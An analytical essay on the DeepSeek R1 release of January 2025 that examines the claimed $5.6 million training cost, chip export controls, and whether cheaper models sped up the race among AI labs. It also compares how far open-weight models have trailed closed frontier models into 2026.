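# The DeepSeek shock of January 2025 and the pressure on AI labs to race

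## What happened in January 2025, and the argument built on it

The DeepSeek shock began in late January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, published R1, an AI model about as good as the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold to developers. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and owned by a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Anyone could download R1, and using it cost very little. Within about a week, shares in chip companies fell, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring releases forward, and President Trump told American industry to concentrate on winning.

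An argument about AI safety grew out of that week. If a newcomer can reach the front of the field for a few million dollars, the leading companies face more rivals and hurry as a result. A company or country that slows down for safety then loses its place and gets little in return. Whether the argument holds depends partly on technical details and partly on the order of events.

### How developers make and sell such a model

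Most of the computing behind R1 went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. DeepSeek did this in 2024, when it trained an earlier model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. R1 is V3 with further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well.

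*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek applied this to reasoning. The model was given maths, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. It wrote a group of 16 answers to each question, and training made the above-average answers in each group more likely and the others less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer and it began going back over its own steps. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This model was a prototype, and DeepSeek added further rounds of training to make the text readable and the model useful for ordinary requests. A model trained this way to write out intermediate steps before it answers is called a reasoning model. OpenAI had released an early version of the first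 well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

Training produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers. OpenAI kept o1's weights private and sold access by the token through an API, which lets other people's software use the model. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run it, modify it or sell access to it.

US export controls limit which advanced chips companies may sell to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China specifically to comply with those controls (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). So a strong model from DeepSeek was bound to start a debate about whether the controls worked.

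### What R1 offered at release

DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" in its announcement. The scores below come from Guo and colleagues, who took the o1 figures from OpenAI's own reports because they had trouble reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition maths | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | competition maths | 97.3 | 96.4 |
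| LiveCodeBench | programming puzzles | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | practical software work | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 is level with o1 in maths but well behind it on obscure facts. On the two tests of practical programming, R1 is about even with o1 on SWE-bench Verified and well behind on the other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found o1 ahead on six of the 11 scores that DeepSeek gave for both models. It suspected that o1 was still a little better overall, since companies tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well. Ordinary users had trouble telling the two apart. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after adjustment for style.

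That makes R1 a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. It was still behind what the American labs had developed. OpenAI had already unveiled o1's successor, o3, and its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, described R1 as "on par with where we were a number of months ago". Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind, based on a comparison of V3 with the leading labs' models. A company that reaches a given level some months after the leader, usually for less money, is often called a fast follower. It is fair to describe DeepSeek as both a frontier developer and a fast follower, and much of the later disagreement comes from people using only one of these descriptions.

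Three things besides the scores made people notice. R1 showed its reasoning to the user, which was unusual then. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and expressly let customers train other models on R1's outputs, a practice known as distillation. It had done some distilling itself and published six small models taught by R1. (Kahn wrote that R1 could run on a laptop. That can only be true of the small ones, since R1 has 671 billion parameters.)

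DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output and $0.55 per million tokens of input, while OpenAI's o1, as VentureBeat reported, cost $60 and $15, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI thought this gap mostly reflected a large markup by OpenAI and almost none by DeepSeek, rather than how much more cheaply DeepSeek could make or run a model. The price also doesn't show what the model cost to build, though people repeatedly confused the two in January 2025.

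### From V3 to the "wake-up call"

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave a headline training cost of $5.576 million, which covered only the rental value of the chips for the final training run. This figure later caused the alarm, though it had been public for about a month when the shares fell. On 10 January 2025 DeepSeek released a phone app, which ran on V3.

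R1 came out on Monday 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration. On the 21st OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a company that would spend $500 billion over four years on AI data centers in the United States, including $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says the project would "secure American leadership in AI". On the 23rd Trump signed an executive order on AI that started a review of what the government had done under President Biden's AI order.

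Markets showed little sign of panic for most of that week. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, dates the main price movements to between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated. Economy Middle East reported that the app rose from No. 31 to No. 1 among free apps on the US App Store in a couple of days, reaching the top by Sunday 26 January. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the training cost that same weekend.

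On Monday 27 January Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, lost almost 17% of its value. That evening Kahn explained the fall by saying that chips are among the largest costs of building an advanced model, and that investors had suddenly begun to doubt how many anybody would need.

Trump spoke to House Republicans in Miami from 5:33 p.m. In the most widely quoted line, he said that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries" and that they needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". The full text, in the Trump administration's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), is much more relaxed. He used the word "positive" about the news four times in a few sentences, reasoning that American companies could now get the same result for less money, and added that nobody really knew whether the story was true.

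Altman posted on X later that night. He called R1 impressive for the price, said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", and wrote, "we will pull up some releases." According to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*, he also wrote that OpenAI was excited to continue its research plans and that computing power mattered more than ever. Weil told reporters that the episode "underscores how important it is that the U.S. wins this race". On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

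The coverage conflated three DeepSeek products: R1, the model whose capability impressed people; V3, the model whose cost became famous; and the app that topped the charts, which came out ten days before R1's public release. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) still described the app as powered by V3.

### The argument in five premises

Pieces of the argument were in circulation almost at once. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) opened by observing that DeepSeek appeared to have "shattered a widespread belief" that AI takes many billions of dollars, and Weil's remark about the race came on top of that. Put in order, the whole thing goes like this:

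1. DeepSeek built a near-frontier model cheaply.
2. The entry barrier, meaning the costs that keep would-be competitors out, had therefore fallen, or people believed that it had.
3. More rivals, or closer ones, raise each developer's incentive to go fast.
4. The incumbent labs (those already at the frontier, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) and the US government did speed up because of DeepSeek.
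5. Restraint therefore became harder to justify. Restraint here means deliberately slowing, delaying or putting conditions on the development or release of AI for the sake of safety, whether one lab does it alone or governments require it.

The middle of the argument is what people in the field call race dynamics, in which each developer goes faster, or takes less care, than it would if it could hold its rivals to the same pace.

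The words "or people believed that it had" matter because belief alone could make labs and government speed up. Even if the $5.6 million figure turned out to be badly misleading and reaching the frontier cost as much as ever, an executive, investor or senator who had read the newspapers and expected ten more DeepSeeks by the summer would still hurry. There is decent evidence that beliefs changed much more than the facts did that month. Epoch AI pointed out that DeepSeek had developed most of what went into R1 gradually over 2024, and that most of the difficulty was in having a good, cheap base model like V3.

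What people believed gives less support to the conclusion about restraint, because "harder to justify" can mean two things. It might mean that a pause would achieve less, since someone else would soon build whatever the pausing lab held back. That depends on how many organizations can actually build a frontier model, which a mistaken headline doesn't change. Or it might mean that a pause had become harder to defend to a board or to Congress, and a mistaken headline can make that much harder. Someone could accept that restraint became politically more difficult in January 2025 and still think the case for it was just as strong as before.

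The claim that labs and government sped up *because of* DeepSeek needs the most care with dates, since plenty of things followed R1 without being caused by it. Stargate was announced one day after R1's release, but OpenAI said in its announcement that construction was already underway in Texas, and a $500 billion project could hardly have been arranged in a day. The executive order came three days after R1 but before the share falls, and in Miami Trump spoke of revoking Biden's AI rules as something he had done "last week", before he turned to the news from China. Both were part of an American push for AI leadership that had begun before the markets noticed DeepSeek. An account that only lists the events of January 2025 will make both look like reactions to it.

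Altman's post is better evidence, since he named R1 and promised earlier releases in it, but it is still only a promise. Showing that DeepSeek changed a launch date would require knowing the date OpenAI had in mind beforehand. This makes o3-mini a hard case, because OpenAI had shown the o3 models before R1 appeared. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed at the time that the promised releases might simply be o3. The American labs were also already racing one another. Weil called AI "a super competitive industry" and took DeepSeek as a sign that the competition was global too. Evidence for the argument would have to show that the labs moved faster than this existing rivalry would have made them move.

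Some in Washington responded to the shock by seeking more government action. The law firm Mintz (2025) told its clients on 30 January that DeepSeek had led lawmakers and companies to call for tighter chip export controls and clearer federal AI standards, and had raised questions about the administration's hands-off approach.

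## What the $5.6 million training cost measured

The claim that DeepSeek built a near-frontier model cheaply depends mostly on the $5.6 million of chip rental for V3's final training run. In January 2025, some people suspected that DeepSeek had made the figure up, but they were probably wrong. Others mistook it for the full cost of the model and compared it with much larger expenses. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for instance, put V3 at a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which is almost certainly wrong.

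### Rebuilding the figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* splits the bill by stage of training. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million GPU-hours for all 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 54 days with 2,048 chips running at once. Context extension then trained the model to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and post-training turned it from a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. DeepSeek also reported that it never had to go back to an earlier point and repeat part of the run, a common source of extra training costs.

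The $2 hourly rate is DeepSeek's own assumption. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the $5.6 million estimates what renting the chips would have cost. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, uses a market price of $30,000 for one H100, the chip that Nvidia modified to make the H800. At that price, buying 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, or 11 times the headline training cost.

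### Checking the hours

DeepSeek could have understated its GPU-hours, and nobody outside the company saw the logs. But anyone can estimate how much arithmetic a model of this design needs and ask whether the reported hours would cover it. Epoch AI did this with a standard rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which Epoch AI rounded to 3 × 10²⁴.

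An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek mostly used. At full speed, the whole job would take around 610,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.2 million. DeepSeek reported over four times as many hours, so its chips did useful arithmetic at about 23% of their maximum rate. That is rather low, whereas the percentage would probably look suspiciously high if DeepSeek had underreported its hours. Epoch AI wrote that the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive.

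The weak point in the cost estimate is the number of training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters, because DeepSeek published the weights, but outsiders have to take the token count on trust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point in a footnote to his essay a few days after the fall in share prices, though he accepted the figure (Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). Cost rises in proportion to tokens, so if DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much text, pretraining would have cost about $11 million. That would embarrass DeepSeek, but it wouldn't change the overall assessment much.

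Part of the disbelief came from comparing V3 with Meta's models. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train as V3 but does significantly worse on benchmarks. Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11 times V3's total. Epoch AI attributed the gap between V3 and the 70B model to design improvements that Meta's model lacked, and thought better data might also have helped.

### Adding the reasoning stage

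DeepSeek did not say in January 2025 how much the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 had cost, so Epoch AI estimated it. Epoch AI inferred about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens from graphs in the R1 paper. It took the batch size, 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers to each, from an earlier DeepSeek paper. On these assumptions, the first round of reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost roughly $1 million. Epoch AI used that figure as its estimate for the whole process of turning V3 into R1, and warned that the batch size was the biggest uncertainty.

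DeepSeek's own number came out in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper (Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The supplementary material gave a total of $294,000, the first estimate of R1's training cost that the company had released, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* has the breakdown, again at $2 an hour:

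- $202,000 for the prototype, R1-Zero, which ran on 512 H800s for about 198 hours
- $10,000 for creating the examples used in the later rounds of training
- $82,000 for R1 itself, on the same 512 chips for about 80 hours

Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high, probably because DeepSeek used a smaller batch size, having the model write 16 answers to each question instead of 64. Including V3, the final training runs behind R1 cost about $5.9 million.

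People also misread the $294,000 figure for training R1. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared it with Amodei's 2024 projection that training a new model could one day cost upwards of $100 billion, and concluded that the projection had been "completely shot down". Even with the roughly $6 million for the base model, which the article mentions, the cost of matching an existing model doesn't show what a much larger future model would cost. Amodei had written in January that producing R1, given V3, was "probably very cheap".

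### What the figure leaves out

Right after giving the $5.6 million total, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes the costs of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component and train again to measure its effect. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of training an early R1-series model, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

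The experiments alone probably cost more than the final run. Labs usually test ideas on thousands of small models before committing to a large one, and Interconnects guessed that experiments for V3's pretraining used two to four times the reported computing. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million. The guess is based on common practice, since nobody outside DeepSeek has the records. The V3 paper also lists 139 technical authors. Interconnects estimated that running the whole company for a year cost closer to $500 million, with wide error bars.

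The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. The other 30,000 or so would mostly be H20s, a version for China that is worse for training. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Elsewhere in the piece, it says only that it is "confident" hardware spending was well over $500 million, which is probably the safer number to quote. If the 50,000 is right, the cluster that trained V3 used about 4% of those chips.

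SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips might be wrong. The firm published its conclusion but not the evidence for it, at least outside its paid products. Amodei took the number from SemiAnalysis, so he isn't an independent source for it. He valued the chips at about $1 billion and added that nobody could be certain the report was true. Interconnects cited a range of 20,000 to 50,000, but the upper end also came from Patel of SemiAnalysis, and the range was in equivalents of the A100, an older and slower chip. The H100s are the most doubtful part of the estimate, because US rules had banned their sale to China from the start. DeepSeek has acknowledged having H800s, and also A100s, which it used to prepare its reasoning experiments on a smaller model. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia confirmed that the H800s in the R1 run had arrived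 before the export restrictions covered them.

Even if the $1.6 billion figure is accurate, it isn't the cost of V3, because DeepSeek also uses the chips to run its app and train other models, and shares them with High-Flyer, which uses some for trading. The $6 million figure isn't the full cost either. Patel and colleagues reasonably compared it to taking one line from a product's bill of materials and calling it the price of the product. The Decoder reported that estimates of V3's cost ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, and much of that spread probably reflects disagreement about what to count.

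Later figures give a better idea of DeepSeek's actual budget. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Huxiu, cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025, including rented servers and purchased chips. That is about 30 times the headline training cost of V3. It is well below what Interconnects had guessed for a year's operations, but it leaves out salaries and chips bought earlier. In the first seven months of 2026, the figure was about 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.5 billion). *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (Li, 2026) reported that by that July, surging computing costs had pushed the company to rethink its long resistance to outside investors.

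### How DeepSeek kept the run cheap

The largest saving came from the design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" model every parameter works on every token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small subnetworks, the experts, plus one more that handles every token. A router scores the 256 for each token and sends the token to the best eight. This is why only 37 billion parameters count in the formula above. A dense model with 671 billion would need 18 times as much arithmetic, and at the same efficiency its pretraining would have cost about $97 million. (It would probably also have been a better model, so the true saving is smaller than 18-fold.)

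Routers in mixture-of-experts models, an old design, have long been known to overuse a few experts, which become bottlenecks while the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the experts' scores after every training step, lowering them slightly for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

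DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. Because 8 bits cover a narrow range, scaling numbers to fit one unusually large value can round the others to nearly zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups (128 at a time for the values passing through the network), so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also found that the H800 kept too few digits when adding up long sums, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. It kept sensitive parts of the model at higher precision throughout. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. Patel and colleagues note that leading American labs had been training in 8 bits for some time, so the technique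 was less novel than some coverage suggested.

Training V3 also required moving a lot of data between chips. The model's experts don't fit on one chip, so DeepSeek spread them over 64, and nearly every token has to travel to its experts and back at nearly every layer. Epoch AI calculated that sending tokens to their experts, in the forward direction only, could take over 11 days if all of the traffic went over the slower network between machines. With the return trips and the backward pass included, communication could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek used a schedule it calls DualPipe, in which the chips calculate on one batch of data while another batch is in transit. It also limited each token to four machines, so that more of the traffic used the faster links inside a machine. These choices reflect the export controls, because the H800 calculates as fast as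 an H100, but Nvidia had cut the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips.

Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for compressing attention memory, reduced the cost of running the model more than the cost of training it. As a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token, and with long texts this record fills the chip's memory. DeepSeek stores a short summary of each token and reconstructs the full record when needed. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in memory at about 93%. They also reported that the method took several months of staff and chip time to develop, none of which is included in the $5.6 million.

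According to Interconnects, it is debatable which of these methods mattered most. DeepSeek had already used its versions of mixture of experts and compressed attention in V2, released in May 2024.

### Whether the cost was on trend

Amodei argued that V3's low cost fit an existing trend. Labs keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, and he guessed that these improvements together cut the cost of a given level of capability about fourfold each year. American models of the same class were up to a year older, so matching them should by then have cost about a quarter as much. He also said V3 was somewhat worse, by a factor of about two "on the scaling curve", which means that the American models were as good as V3 would have been with twice the computing. Together, these two factors imply that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models.

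Testing this requires the training cost of an American model. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, but declined to give an exact figure. If it cost $30 million, an illustrative figure rather than a reported one, the trend predicts an eighth of that for V3, or $3.75 million. V3's $5.6 million would then be more than the trend predicts. If Sonnet cost more than about $45 million, V3 cost less than the trend predicts.

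The one-year gap is also on the long side. Amodei dated Sonnet's training to 9 to 12 months before his essay and V3's to the last two months of 2024, and elsewhere he described American models as "7-10 months older". An eight-month gap raises the expected cost to about $6 million, very close to what DeepSeek reported.

Amodei's estimate of V3's weakness is harder to check. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V3 beat the October 2024 version of Sonnet by 39.2 to 16.0 on the AIME and by 90.2 to 78.3 on MATH-500. It lost by 42.0 to 50.8 on SWE-bench Verified and by 59.1 to 65.0 on graduate-level science. Amodei relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests, which outsiders can't see, and he admitted that a single number for quality is a crude average. But V3 probably owes some of its strength in maths to what it learned from the R1-series model, whose cost isn't included in the $5.6 million. If the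 two models were equally good, the factor of two would not apply.

The fourfold rate was a guess, but it had support. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed about threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, for a combined rate of about 3.9-fold a year.

A later estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is higher. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, then measured how much capability rises with more computing within families of models that Meta had trained by the same recipe. This let them calculate how much frontier models had improved each year beyond what their extra computing would explain. Converting that improvement into computing saved, they estimated that the computing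 needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, not counting any fall in hardware prices.

The table shows V3's expected cost under each set of assumptions, starting from an assumed $30 million for Sonnet. DeepSeek's actual figure was $5.6 million.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time between the two models | V3 is 2x weaker | V3 is equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12 months | $3.8 million | $7.5 million |
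| 4x | 8 months | $6.0 million | $11.9 million |
| 6x | 12 months | $2.5 million | $5.0 million |
| 6x | 8 months | $4.5 million | $9.1 million |

V3 comes within a factor of about two of the prediction every time, sometimes above and sometimes below. This is good evidence that V3 was roughly on trend, but rather weak evidence for Amodei's stronger claim that it was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

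The sixfold estimate shouldn't carry much weight here. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1x to 50x. V3 would have been a real breakthrough at the low end, which means no progress at all, and a waste of money at the high end. The range is wide mostly because their three families of Meta models disagree. Two imply fourfold or fivefold gains a year, and the third implies twentyfold, a result they were suspicious of but had no strong reason to throw out. Without the third family, their estimate is close to Amodei's guess.

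Amodei had reasons to play DeepSeek down, because Anthropic competes with it and he wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. He is also the only source for what Sonnet cost. But he didn't dispute DeepSeek's figure, only the comparisons people made with it. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, separately found the figure plausible and saw no evidence of underreporting. If Epoch's estimate of a six-month American lead in software efficiency is also right, the leading labs could have trained a model like V3 for less than DeepSeek did.

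V3 cost about a fifth as much as an American model from earlier in 2024, assuming that model cost $30 million. The claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much would require the American model to have cost $280 million. A lab that already planned on costs falling fourfold a year had little to learn from the $5.6 million figure. Amodei thought the novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

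## Whether it became easier to enter the frontier

V3 cost about what the existing trend predicted, so its cost alone doesn't show that the barrier to entry fell in January 2025, though steadily falling costs can also lower a barrier. How much they had lowered this one depends on what a newcomer is trying to do. Matching a model that someone else released a year earlier, being first to a new level of capability, and serving a model to millions of customers all have different costs. In most of the public debate about R1, people treated these as a single price of entry.

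### Matching, leading and serving

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei used made-up numbers to explain why the cost of matching an existing model can fall while the cost of leading does not. Suppose a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. If researchers then find a way to train twice as efficiently, a model that solves 60% costs only $50 million. Amodei argued that a lab that had budgeted $100 million will still spend that much or more to get past 60%, because a smarter model is worth so much.

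The table below applies the same logic over several years. It assumes that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fourfold a year, which was Amodei's guess, and that the leading lab triples its training budget every year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's spending on a new level | $100 million (level A) | $300 million (level B) | $900 million (level C) |
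| Cost of reaching level A | $100 million | $25 million | $6 million |
| Cost of reaching level B | not yet reached | $300 million | $75 million |

After two years, reaching level A costs a sixteenth of what it did, while being first costs nine times as much. The fall in the cost of level A therefore doesn't show that the frontier has become easier to enter.

In the table, a follower that stays exactly one year behind pays $25 million in year 1 and $75 million in year 2, so its bill also triples. Falling costs make a fixed capability cheap, but they don't make it cheap to keep up with a leader whose budget is growing. Still, the follower always pays only a twelfth of what the leader pays in the same year.

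An efficient design like V3's makes each answer cheaper, but the total cost of serving customers still depends on how many there are. A company with ten million new users needs enough chips to answer them all.

### Amodei's crossover point

Amodei thought R1 had come out at an unusual moment, when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and every lab was still spending little on it. Raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could make a good reasoning model cheaply. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, as labs raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

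In an interview with ChinaTalk, he predicted that several companies would soon make models of R1's quality very cheaply, while several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend far more on much more powerful ones. In his view, what had changed was that there was one more competitor.

He was right that reinforcement learning offered cheap gains. Anthropic's chief science officer later reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, so nearly all of that improvement must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

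The forecast that the moment would pass quickly was less accurate. Taboga lists the Chinese companies that followed DeepSeek with open-weight models in 2025: Alibaba with Qwen3 in April, Moonshot AI with Kimi K2 and Z.ai with GLM-4.5 in July, and MiniMax with M2 in October. DeepSeek itself released an improved R1 in May and V3.2 in December. Epoch AI has scored many of these models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimated how many arithmetic operations their training took.

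| Model | Released | Index score | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 144.6 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
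| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

Three other Chinese companies matched or passed the updated R1 within about eight months, using little more computing than DeepSeek had. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a ninetieth of the estimated training operations. At DeepSeek V3's cost per operation, its final training run would have cost about $10 million.

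The comparison with the American models is uncertain, though. Epoch AI labels both computing figures for those models speculative, and the scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact order in the table is unreliable.

Taken literally, Amodei's forecast was wrong. A year after R1, more companies could make good reasoning models, and they could still do it cheaply. His defenders might answer that "good" meant close to the best available, and that the best models had since improved. That defense depends on whether these companies were falling further behind the leaders.

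### How far behind the followers are

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this directly with 17 benchmarks. It measured the time between a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and R1 passed several of the same scores 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. The gap was smallest around R1's release and had grown since. This is the best evidence in Amodei's favour, and it fits his account of leaders pulling away as they spent more on reinforcement learning.

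Other groups have measured the gap in similar ways. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, and its later work, collected in *Open-weight models*, covers hacking ability and visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested hacking ability, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

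| Test | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking, UK institute | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
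| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The private benchmarks, whose questions aren't published, show about twice the gap of the public ones, probably because developers of open models train towards the public tests or let some of the questions leak into their training data. The public benchmarks therefore probably understate the gap, but the private ones may overstate it. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. Testers also try more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck.

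All these figures measure only gaps that an open model has already closed, so they don't include a recent jump by the leader. In June 2026 the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. By yaroslavvb's measure it was 3.4 months behind, because a closed model had reached that level in March. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to match it.

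The gap is now probably four to ten months, with the higher end more likely for difficult work. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind the frontier in January 2025. Since then, the size of the gap has probably changed less than the number of companies that are that far behind.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the strongest newcomer since R1. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That was three points below the leader, compared with a gap of nine for the best open model a month earlier.

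Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that K3 and a new Alibaba model had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. The claim is only just defensible for K3, since Artificial Analysis judged it comparable to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 12 weeks earlier.

K3 looks much less like a cheap entrant than R1 did. Moonshot made no claim of unusually cheap training, and it charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. K3 also wrote about twice as many tokens as the median model to get through the same tests, which used up some of the saving. Taboga compared what it cost to run the whole Artificial Analysis suite:

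| Model | Cost of running the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 | 177 |

K3 cost 29% less to use than its nearest American rival but ran at half the speed. By contrast, R1's price had been about 1/27 of o1's. A customer who wanted a low price in July 2026 would have chosen GLM-5.2 and accepted a weaker model.

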